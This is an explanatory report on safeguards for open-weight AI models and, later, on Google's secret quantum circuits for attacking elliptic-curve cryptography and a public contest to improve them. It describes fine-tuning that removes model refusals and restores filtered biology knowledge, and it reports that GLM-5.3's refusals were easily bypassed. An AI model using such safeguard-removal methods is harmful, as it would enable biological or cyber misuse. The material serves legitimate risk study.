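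Ten thousand steps is also not much of an obstacle, because anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in rented chip time. Good training material may be much harder to get. The deliberately harmless documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed had cost over $200,000 to produce. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to find what the filter removed.

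### Biology models whose missing data is public

Some open models work with DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, but the same ability might help someone make a virus more dangerous. Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, and its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed many viral proteins from its training data. These exclusions made both models worse at viral tasks.

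Much of the data these filters remove is public, though, so the filtering is easier to undo. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on some viruses and tested it on a related species they held back. After less than an hour on one H100 chip, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training.

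The knowledge carried over less well to more distant relatives. When Wei and colleagues held back a whole genus, a larger group of species, one model improved by about 20 percent after 1,000 steps and the other showed no significant gain after 2,000. Fine-tuning also raised the match between Evo 2's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. That is still a weak match, but close to what a comparable model without a filter achieved.

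Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also tested Evo 2 with hostile fine-tuning, which improved some of its risky abilities. Neither team could measure exactly how much of the filter's effect it had undone, because nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 without the filter.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, solved this by training both versions themselves. They built protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. The filter was highly selective. Moving from the smallest model to the largest improved predictions of mutations in viral proteins only 36 percent as much with filtering as without it, but 99 percent as much for other proteins.

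Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of chip time. The cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If the cost grew in proportion to size, undoing the filter in a model with a trillion weights would cost about $27,000. That might stop a hobbyist, but probably not a well-funded group. The estimate is very rough, because the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and it measured skill at prediction, which is very different from the ability to cause harm.

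In a more hopeful result, models trained without data on a family of viruses mostly still performed poorly on that family, even after training on others. Controlling access to data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore work as a safeguard, at least for data that laboratories have not yet published.

Removing a model's safeguards takes less skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes filters on biology models as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them, and argues that AI agents can now help remove such safeguards. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, goes further, arguing that if an agent can do the engineering, tamper resistance is only a matter of how much an attacker must spend.

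### Can training make ignorance last longer?

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, tried to raise that cost in *DETER*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step in the opposite direction, adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text.

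They counted how much medical text it then took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers:

| Size of model | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
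| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The trend is encouraging because the advantage grows with size, and suppression did little damage to general ability. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a similar method, training models on false biology, but it brought no clear benefit and often increased the knowledge they wanted to suppress.

The 2.09 million tokens are only about a hundredth of a percent of what the largest model read in training. The figure can't be compared directly with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual questions. Throughout a longer attack, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models scored lower on medical questions than models that had only been filtered. But by the end they hid medical knowledge no better than models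 trained with the finer filter from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which removes individual words instead of whole documents. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on a much larger model, with a real attacker's goals in mind, before developers could rely on suppression.

### Attacking your own model first

Another approach is to test the worst case before release, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to a level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with known threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

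Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with expert staff and more than a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools. First they trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. Then they trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

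The biology version beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, on only one of the company's four tests, and by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. On four more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than an open DeepSeek model with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions.

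Wallace and colleagues gave the hostile training only to gpt-oss, not to the other open models they compared it with. Those models would probably have improved too, so the study is more likely to overstate than understate what gpt-oss added. That makes OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss easier to defend, though the company was evaluating its own product.

The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles, but this hardly improved its hacking. It still scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures happened because the model misjudged how long commands would take, used its tools badly or gave up on a promising idea too soon, which had little to do with security.

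The study also includes evidence that removing half of the documents on a subject may leave a model plenty to learn from. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way.

A worst-case test can also go out of date, because attackers can use training methods that didn't exist when the developer ran it. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, describes a model that starts from the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all of its improvement to further training. Within two months of GLM-5.2's release, that training had more than doubled its results on tests of writing exploits. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June would have been accurate only if it had accounted for this gain, and Z.ai admits that cyber ability grew "faster than we expected".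 Another company with enough money and skill could have downloaded GLM-5.2 and achieved much the same.

### What two weeks can achieve

A third answer is to delay the release briefly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 for two weeks from August 14, 2026. The company used the time to let security partners test the model and to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

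Two weeks is long enough for outside experts to try a model and for the developer to discover that it is more dangerous than expected. The chance to cancel the release at that point is the most valuable part of the delay, provided the developer is really willing to do so. Partners can also warn the makers of important software and help them fix the most urgent flaws.

They can't fix most of the flaws. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 flaws its models had found and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to baeke.info (2026). Fixing those in two weeks would have meant fixing about 170 a day. Anthropic's partners had months with Claude Mythos Preview and still fell far behind on fixes.

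A delay can't make safeguards last either. Whatever Z.ai did to strengthen the model's refusals, Fasano and colleagues got past them easily a month later. By early September, the model's page on Hugging Face listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

It is unclear whether the delay will become normal practice. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, without the delay, while the main model was still under review. OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for their strongest hacking models with no end date, but a company that intends to publish its weights can't do the same.

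### Matching the measure to the harm

Filtering training data suits biology best. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it works for precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training documents. It does not seem to work for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to trick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Even in biology it is only a partial defence, and Tse and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which ability.

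Delaying a release helps with harms that people can fix quickly, such as flaws in software that updates itself. It helps much less with biological threats, where preparing for a new one may mean developing a vaccine. Worst-case testing is useful for both if the tests resemble the real danger, but it protects people only if developers stop the release when the results are bad.

Filtering is much harder to use against hacking. To find a flaw, a model has to read code closely and notice where the code does something its author didn't intend, which it also has to do to fix an ordinary bug. To carry out an attack, it has to use tools, recover from errors and keep track of a long task. Programmers pay for these same abilities. A developer could remove every article about hacking from the training data and the model would still have most of the necessary skills, and an attacker could supply the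 articles later.

The failures of gpt-oss support this view. It was bad at hacking largely because it was bad at long tasks in general, so a model that is better at long tasks will probably be better at hacking too.

Developers can leave deliberate hacking practice out of a model's training. Z.ai chose to include it, and GLM-5.3 would probably have been less dangerous without it. But Z.ai mainly wanted a model that was better at programming and could also find flaws, and the model's skill at exploiting those flaws grew more than the company intended. Leaving out the practice would also have made the model less useful to the defenders Z.ai said it wanted to help.

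Rathi and Radford suggest that the developer of a closed model could give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. An open developer could similarly publish the filtered version's weights and keep the full version on its own servers. This seems practical for biology, since few people outside the field would miss what the filter removed. It seems less practical for coding, because the public version would have to be noticeably worse at programming, and customers could download a better model from a competitor.

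## Can the design of a quantum attack be kept secret?

In March 2026 Google announced how large a quantum computer would need to be to run its improved attack on cryptography, but kept the attack's design secret. It also published a mathematical proof that the most important part of the design existed. Another researcher worked out a similar design within about two months.

### How Shor's algorithm finds a private key

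Elliptic-curve cryptography uses points on a curve as public keys. On Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, a point is a pair of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) for which *y*² and *x*³ + 7 leave the same remainder when divided by a certain 256-bit prime. A fixed rule, called addition, combines any two points into a third. Everyone uses the same starting point, *P*. Each user chooses a secret number *k*, the private key, and publishes the public key *Q* = *kP*, which is *k* copies of *P* added together.

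A computer needs only a few hundred additions to calculate *Q*, because it can double *P* repeatedly to get 2*P*, 4*P*, 8*P* and so on, then add up the ones it needs. Nobody knows a fast way to get back from *Q* to *k* on an ordinary computer, where the best methods take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Shor's algorithm does it like this:

1. The quantum computer puts two numbers, *u* and *v*, into a combination of all their possible values.
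2. It calculates the point *uP* + *vQ* across this combination. Since *Q* = *kP*, the point equals (*u* + *kv*)*P*.
3. It applies a Fourier transform, an operation that picks out repeating patterns by making most of the amplitudes cancel.
4. It measures the result, which gives two numbers from which an ordinary computer can usually calculate *k*.

The pattern arises because different pairs (*u*, *v*) lead to the same point. Suppose the multiples of *P* start to repeat after 11 and *k* is 3. The pairs (5, 0), (2, 1) and (10, 2) all give 5*P*, because 5, 2 + 3 and 10 + 6 all leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. After the Fourier transform, the machine can only measure pairs (*c*, *d*) in which *d* is the remainder when *kc* is divided by 11. If it measures *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, the attacker looks for a value of *k* for which 4*k* leaves a remainder of 1, and finds 3.

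Nearly all the computation happens in the second step. Together *u* and *v* have 512 binary digits, so the simplest method takes 512 point additions. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) use a standard shortcut that handles 16 digits at a time by looking up one of 65,536 points calculated in advance. This leaves 32 additions. A lookup can replace the first one, and extra work on an ordinary computer makes the last three unnecessary, so the attack needs 28.

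Each of these additions takes a lot of computation because it involves dividing one 256-bit number by another. An ordinary computer discards its intermediate results as it goes, but a quantum circuit has to be reversible, so it must keep them in qubits and later undo the calculations that produced them.

### What Google published

Most of Babbush's co-authors work at Google, and the others at Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency. The team reported two versions of the attack, one needing at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The best earlier design for a fast attack needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits as the new versions. Another earlier design used only 1,100 logical qubits but needed more than 100 billion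 Toffoli gates, which would take far too long to run.

They estimated that either version would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than an earlier estimate of 9 million. The new estimate assumes superconducting qubits that make about one error in a thousand operations. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Other hardware might need fewer qubits. On the same day, a team at the California Institute of Technology estimated that a quantum computer using 26,000 atoms as qubits could break elliptic-curve cryptography in a few days. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026) reports that some experts found the team's assumptions about speed aggressive.

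At an assumed 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, the Google attack would take 18 or 23 minutes. Half of the calculation doesn't depend on the victim's public key, so an attacker could do it in advance and need only 9 or 12 minutes once the key appeared. A Bitcoin payment reveals the sender's public key, and the network takes about 10 minutes on average to record the payment. An attacker might therefore be able to find the private key and redirect the money before the payment went through. Quantum computers built from atoms or ions run a hundred to a thousand times slower, so the first ones would probably threaten only keys that stay exposed for days.

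Estimates like these have been falling for years. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, researchers thought in 2012 that it would take a billion physical qubits to break a commonly used key for RSA, the other main type of public-key cryptography. By 2019 the estimate had fallen to 20 million, and in 2025 Craig Gidney of Google reduced it to less than a million. Google had published those designs.

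### Why Google kept the circuits secret

Babbush and colleagues argue that a detailed design could help attackers. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the product's maker and publish the details after the maker has had time to fix it. They often wait a few months, but longer for flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in hardware. Replacing elliptic-curve cryptography everywhere is much harder than updating one program, so the team thought a longer wait was justified.

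But the team still wanted to disclose the resources the attack needs. If people think it needs a much larger machine than it does, they may put off replacing their cryptography until it is too late. A frightening estimate without evidence could also damage cryptocurrencies, which depend on public confidence, so the team published its numbers with a proof. Google also consulted the US government and urged other researchers to follow its example, according to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026).

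Gidney found the improvement and intended to publish it. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that others objected because some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that a machine able to break cryptography will be built within years, and puts the chance between 10 and 50 percent.

It is unclear whom secrecy would stop. Someone able to build a machine with half a million qubits can presumably hire people to design circuits for it. A reader of Scott Aaronson's blog made this objection when Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, raised the possibility of secrecy in 2025. The argument for secrecy is stronger for hackers who rent a quantum computer over the internet and run a published circuit on it, although the machine's owner could refuse the job.

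### What the proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Google's statement was that it had a circuit of a certain size that correctly performs one point addition on Bitcoin's curve. To prove this, the team wrote a program that takes the secret circuit and

- calculates a digital fingerprint of it, which ties Google to that particular circuit;
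- uses the contents of the circuit to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs;
- simulates the circuit on each input and checks the answer;
- counts the qubits and Toffoli gates.

Software called SP1 then records every step of the program and produces a short proof that the program ran correctly to the end. Anyone can check this proof without seeing the circuit.

This simulator can handle the more than 1,100 qubits in Google's circuit, which an ordinary simulator never could, because a point addition is only arithmetic. The circuit turns one definite input into one definite answer, so the program doesn't have to track an enormous number of amplitudes.

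If the circuit failed on more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing all the tests would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about one in 2¹³⁰. The chance has to be that small because even a tiny change to the circuit produces new tests, so a cheat could keep changing a bad circuit until one version happened to pass. That would take about 2¹³⁰ attempts, far too many for any computer.

An attack can work even if the circuit sometimes makes errors. The consultancy Symbolic Software, in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, objects that the paper doesn't explain how errors build up over 28 additions. The objection is fair but probably minor. Even if each addition were wrong 1 percent of the time and the errors added up, only about a quarter of attacks would fail, and the attacker could try again.

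Readers must still take several other things on trust. The proof covers one point addition, so they must accept the standard methods that turn 28 of them into an attack. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits depends on hardware that nobody has built at that scale, and a proof about a circuit can't show how that hardware would perform. The proof is also reliable only if the program that checks the circuit is correct. And outsiders can't look for further improvements in a circuit they can't see.

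### A forged proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that passed Google's verification and appeared to beat both of Google's circuits. The proof reported 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how two bugs in the checking program made this possible.

Each operation in the circuit file has a number that identifies its type. Google's program didn't check that these numbers were valid, probably to save computing time. Trail of Bits wrote a circuit that used almost 6 million Toffoli gates. It chose invalid numbers that made the program skip the code that counted these gates and go straight to the code that carried them out.

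The other bug let the circuit break the rules of quantum computing. A Toffoli gate flips its third qubit if the first two are both 1. Google's program didn't check that these were three different qubits. If a circuit named the same qubit three times, a 1 became a 0 and a 0 stayed a 0, so the qubit's old value was lost. A real quantum computer can't do this with a Toffoli gate, but the bug let Trail of Bits discard intermediate results and save many qubits.

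Nobody would have believed a count of zero, but Trail of Bits could have made the proof report any number. A dishonest team could have used the bugs to fake a believable breakthrough and frighten cryptocurrency owners. Babbush and colleagues released a corrected version with the same circuits on April 15, and Trail of Bits says the bugs don't affect their scientific claims.

Trail of Bits could find the bugs because Google had published the checking program with good documentation. Nobody could check the hidden circuit in the same way. The proof was meant to spare readers from trusting Google's quantum researchers, but they had to trust a lot of complicated software instead.

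### Two months to a public design

By June 1, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria had published circuits that need similar resources, along with the code to build and test them. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), he says he wanted others to be able to reproduce the result, as earlier researchers in the field had.

The main idea is to split the division in each point addition into two parts. Quantum circuits usually divide with a version of Euclid's algorithm, which reduces two numbers step by step while updating two others to build the answer. Schrottenloher's circuit first reduces the original pair and records which steps it took, then replays the record on a second pair to get the answer. The circuit never has to hold all four numbers at once, and the record is fairly compact.

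Google had already described the key technique in a paper on Decoded Quantum Interferometry, a quantum algorithm for a different purpose. The attack and this algorithm both rely heavily on multiplication, so a better way to multiply helps both. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could uncover the secret by reading its earlier papers, and didn't expect the secret to last the year.

To calculate the number of Toffoli gates in a whole attack, the researchers start with the number for one point addition, add 65,536 for each of three table lookups, and multiply the sum by 28. The whole attack also needs 16 extra qubits.

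| Circuit | One point addition | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,191 qubits, 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 qubits, 2.4 million | 1,208 qubits, 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million | 1,441 qubits, 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 qubits, 1.9 million | 1,462 qubits, 58 million |

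Google rounded its figures for the whole attack up to 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates for one version, and 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates for the other. Schrottenloher's versions use slightly more qubits and about a tenth fewer Toffoli gates.

Some reports confuse the number of gates needed for one point addition with the number needed for the whole attack. Ivezic (2026) says at one point in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* that Google could break elliptic-curve cryptography with about 2.6 million Toffoli gates, but that is the number for a single point addition. At Google's assumed speed, an attack with that many gates would take 39 seconds instead of about 20 minutes. A reader who relied on the wrong figure would expect thieves to be able to intercept payments on networks much faster than Bitcoin's.

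Schrottenloher also went beyond what Google had proved by publishing another version that works for curves based on any prime. Bitcoin's prime is very close to a power of two, which simplifies the arithmetic. At 256 bits, the general version needs the same number of qubits and about 50 percent more Toffoli gates per point addition, so people who use other curves can now estimate their own risk.

Google kept its design secret in March, but better public designs had made it out of date by the end of the year. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the number of logical qubits to 835. A November paper, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), cites designs by the company Initio Intelligence that need 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates for a whole attack, on 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits. At Google's assumed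 speed, 24.9 million gates would take about six minutes, even without any advance work.

### "Just publish openly"

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and concluded that researchers "should just publish openly". He expects that publishing a proof while keeping the design secret would fail again, and he gives three reasons.

Announcing a secret attack design attracts attention. Few people work on quantum computing, so publicity can greatly increase the number who work on a particular problem. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes a public contest, partly inspired by Google's announcement, to improve the attack.

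Gidney's second reason is that people solve a problem more easily when they know it has a solution. He mentions George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Schrottenloher knew roughly what qubit and gate counts he should be able to reach, so he had reason to keep going if an early attempt needed more.

The third is that criminals and governments can learn from the proof whom to threaten. Nobody has much reason to force the circuit out of Google's researchers today, because no machine can run it. But if a large enough quantum computer existed, a proof that only a few people knew a much more efficient attack would put those people in danger.

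This one case can't show how long such secrets usually last. Google had already published the most important idea, and the secret might have lasted longer if it hadn't. But to withhold that idea, Google would also have had to hold back its work on other algorithms, including ones with useful applications. A reader of Aaronson's blog recalled that in 2017 someone announced an attack on ordinary cryptography without giving the details, and others worked it out within a week.

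Gidney's second reason also applies to the estimate. Even without a proof, a credible announcement that 1,200 logical qubits are enough would encourage others to look for the design. Someone who wants to keep the design secret may therefore have to hide the estimate too, which would deprive defenders of a warning.

In *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Aaronson predicted that researchers would at some point stop publishing estimates of what it takes to break cryptography, and thought they might have stopped already. He compared their position to that of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who worked out in 1940 how much uranium a bomb would need and told only the military.

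An important weakness of the comparison is that organisations can replace vulnerable cryptography today, whereas civilians in 1940 could do little to protect themselves from an atomic bomb. An estimate helps organisations decide how quickly to make the change.

The cryptographer Nadia Heninger persuaded Aaronson to lean towards publication. Aaronson writes in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits* that she told him cryptographers had debated this for decades and firmly favoured publishing, often after a waiting period of about 90 days. When Google's proof came out, he wrote in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* that he doubted it would help for long and that the security experts he most respected still said to publish.

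A 90-day wait makes sense when someone can fix the problem in that time. Replacing public-key cryptography will take many organisations years, so a wait that covered the whole transition could last into the 2030s, whereas Google's secret lasted 63 days. Secrecy could still be worth trying if an attack needed only a slightly better machine than those available and a few companies could fix the vulnerability quickly, but that wasn't the situation in March 2026.

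Google's decision to withhold the circuits also risked setting a bad precedent. Symbolic Software worried that less trustworthy groups would do the same and expect people to accept claims that nobody could fully examine. It called for independent researchers to reproduce the result, which Schrottenloher then did. His circuits gave organisations much better evidence for the estimate than the proof had, because anyone can study them.

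### Who needs the estimates?

A bank can protect itself without seeing the quantum circuit for an attack. It needs to know roughly how large a machine would threaten its systems, how quickly companies are building such machines, and how long its own move to post-quantum cryptography will take. Estimates like Google's help with the size of the machine, but nobody can say much with confidence about how quickly one will be built. In an April 29, 2026 post titled *Will you heed my warnings NOW?*, Aaronson wrote that some of the hardware experts he trusts most think a machine able to break cryptography in current use should be possible by around 2029.

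Governments and companies have to set deadlines despite this uncertainty. The US standards agency NIST published its final timetable on October 27, 2026, in a report by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) gives the main dates, and Google has set an earlier one for itself:

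| Deadline | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Google stops relying on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography |
| 2030 | US federal agencies use post-quantum methods to agree on encryption keys |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, still allowing them but discouraging their use |
| 2031 | US federal agencies use post-quantum digital signatures |
| After 2035 | NIST's standards no longer allow the old methods |

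The 2030 deprecation covers every approved key size, so a company can't avoid it by using longer keys (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*). Coker (2026) writes in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that agencies should start with their most sensitive systems. The federal deadlines don't bind most private companies, but NIST (2026) hopes they will use the report in their own planning. Many will have to if they sell software to the government.

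If a quantum computer capable of the attack arrived in 2029, even agencies that met every federal deadline would be too late. Moving to the replacement encryption faster is also risky, because it is newer and people can make mistakes installing it. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) notes that the two main US standards rely on the same family of mathematics, while the backup method for agreeing on keys is still unfinished. It also reports that federal agencies are urging a faster move because recent AI discoveries affect some cryptography.

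An organisation can reduce this risk by designing systems that let it replace one cryptographic method with another without rebuilding everything. The security specialist Bruce Schneier supports Google's 2029 deadline for this reason, even though he doesn't expect a useful quantum computer anywhere near that year (Schneier (2026)).

### Stored secrets and signatures

People use public-key cryptography to keep messages secret and to sign things, and the two uses become vulnerable at different times. Attackers can store encrypted messages and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. If a hospital sends records in 2029 that must stay private for 20 years, a machine built any time before 2049 could expose them.

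A digital signature shows that a message, payment or software update comes from the right person. An attacker gains nothing by storing signatures now, because forging one requires the private key, and finding that key requires a quantum computer. A company is therefore safe if it replaces its signatures before such a machine exists and stops accepting the old kind. An attacker could still put an old date on a forged contract, so people who rely on old signatures will need other evidence of when each was made.

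This difference is a good reason to replace the encryption of long-lived secrets first. Keeping an attack secret can help protect encryption and signatures only by delaying the attack. A two-month delay hardly matters for a medical record that has to stay private for 20 years, but a delay of several years could give a slow company time to replace its signatures.

Many devices will install new software only if its signature matches a key that the manufacturer built in. If the manufacturer can't change that key remotely, a car or factory controller sold in 2027 may still rely on it in 2045. Buyers of these devices should therefore ask for post-quantum signatures now, even though nobody can forge today's signatures yet.

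Cryptocurrencies have a harder problem, because only the owner of a coin can move it to a safer address. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoins are vulnerable, including many whose owners have probably lost their keys or died. Of all vulnerable bitcoins, more than 1.7 million are in an early type of address that displays the public key to everyone, so a thief with even a slow quantum computer could take as long as needed to find each private key. The Bitcoin community could agree to freeze or destroy these coins first, but that would take them from any owners who are still alive.

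## What happened when people and AI agents improved a quantum attack in public?

Blockchain companies need to know how soon someone could use a quantum computer to steal coins. On May 30, 2026, one of them, Eigen Labs, opened a public contest called ECDSA.Fail to reduce the computing resources the attack needs. Gidney calls the contest a direct consequence of Google's March paper. More than 100 people took part, working with AI agents. Within eight weeks, their best circuit scored less than half as much as Google's on a measure of the resources needed, although the two circuits don't perform quite the same task.

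### How the contest worked

The contestants worked on point addition, the operation that the fast version of the attack repeats 28 times. The organisers provided a working but inefficient circuit, a public code repository, a program that checked and scored new circuits, and a leaderboard. Contestants copied a circuit from the repository, changed it and submitted the result. If the new circuit passed the checks and improved the score, its code went online with the contestant's name and the AI model used, so anyone could build on it. *ECDSA.Fail*, a September 2026 paper by the organisers and contestants, reports more than 400 such improvements.

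The checker tested each circuit on 9,024 pairs of points, much as Google's proof had done. It checked that the circuit added the points correctly, returned its scratch qubits to zero and left no stray phase, which is a shift in an amplitude that a simple measurement wouldn't show. Nonzero scratch qubits or a stray phase would stop wrong answers from cancelling in Shor's algorithm, even if every addition were correct.

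A circuit's score was the largest number of qubits it used at once multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates it ran, and lower scores were better. The score combines machine size with a rough measure of running time. It leaves out error correction and how many gates can run in parallel, both of which greatly affect what a real attack would need.

### From 10.75 billion to 1.26 billion

| Circuit | Qubits | Average Toffoli gates | Score |
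|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' starting circuit | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
| Best score by July 26 | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 billion |
| Best score reported later | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.259 billion |
| Fewest qubits by July 26 | 825 | 489,161,900 | 404 billion |

The best score fell by 86.1 percent in eight weeks. Much of that improvement was catching up with published designs, which were better than the starting circuit. A 2017 design needed 2,330 qubits for a point addition, according to *Why the Quantum Attack on ECC Keeps Getting Cheaper*. Schrottenloher's rebuild of Google's secret circuits, which appeared days after the contest opened, would have scored about 2.7 billion. The contestants' best circuit in July scored about 45 percent lower.

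Some contestants tried to use as few qubits as possible, however many gates that took. They got down to 825 qubits by July 26 and later to 813. The 825-qubit circuit uses 376 times as many Toffoli gates as the one with the best score in July. At the speed Google assumed, 28 additions with this circuit would take about 57 hours. That is far too slow to intercept a Bitcoin payment, but fast enough to steal from an old address whose public key is permanently visible.

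Saving a qubit takes far more Toffoli gates as circuits get smaller. Going from 1,158 qubits to 1,151 added about a thousand gates per qubit saved, while going from 828 to 826 added more than 15 million per qubit. The large and small circuits divide numbers in different ways, so someone may still find a more efficient design in between.

### Did the contestants beat Google?

A point addition adds a second point to a point held in qubits. In the contest, the checker supplied the second point as an ordinary pair of numbers. In the fast attack, the quantum computer looks up the second point in a table. The lookup depends on other qubits, so the second point is a superposition of up to 65,536 possible points.

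Knowing the second point in advance allows shortcuts. For example, a circuit multiplying by a known number can skip the work for every binary digit that is 0, which it couldn't do if the digit were a combination of 0 and 1. An attacker could use the contest's circuits in an older version of the attack that adds known points, but that takes roughly 450 additions instead of 28.

The contest team adapted its best July circuit to look up the second point when needed and erase it afterwards. The new version uses 1,162 qubits and 1,684,161 Toffoli gates, 11 more qubits and about 30 percent more gates than the July circuit. It gave the right result and left its qubits clean on 99.8 percent of 100,000 random inputs. Its score is 1.96 billion, compared with about 2.99 billion for the faster of Google's two circuits, so the contestants' advantage over Google is closer to a third than a half.

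Twenty-eight of these additions would take 47 million Toffoli gates, or about 12 minutes at Google's assumed speed. The remaining errors would spoil roughly 5 percent of attacks, in which case the attacker could try again. But nobody has joined the 28 additions into a complete attack. The team tested the lookup on tables of up to 32 entries, one entry at a time, and relied on a mathematical argument that it would also work on combinations of entries.

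The team also set its data cutoff to when a contest circuit first scored less than half of Google's figure. This produced a striking headline result, but it was based on the version in which the second point is known in advance. The team explains the difference in the paper and does not claim that its circuits are better than Google's in every respect.

*Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a later circuit that performs a point addition with 893 qubits while staying within Google's published limit on Toffoli gates. The smaller of Google's two circuits uses 1,175 qubits.

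### What people and AI agents contributed

The hardest part of a point addition is a division, and the largest improvements came from better ways to do it. The starting circuit kept a bulky record of each division to reverse the calculation later. Contestants got down to about 2,000 qubits by shortening and reusing this record. They then switched to the compact record-and-replay method that Schrottenloher had used, and reached 1,168 qubits.

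The contest records show no agent taking that method from Google's earlier paper before Schrottenloher did. This may be weak evidence about the agents' ability, since the contest was only days old and few people had joined. Once his design was public, agents quickly built and refined circuits that used the method.

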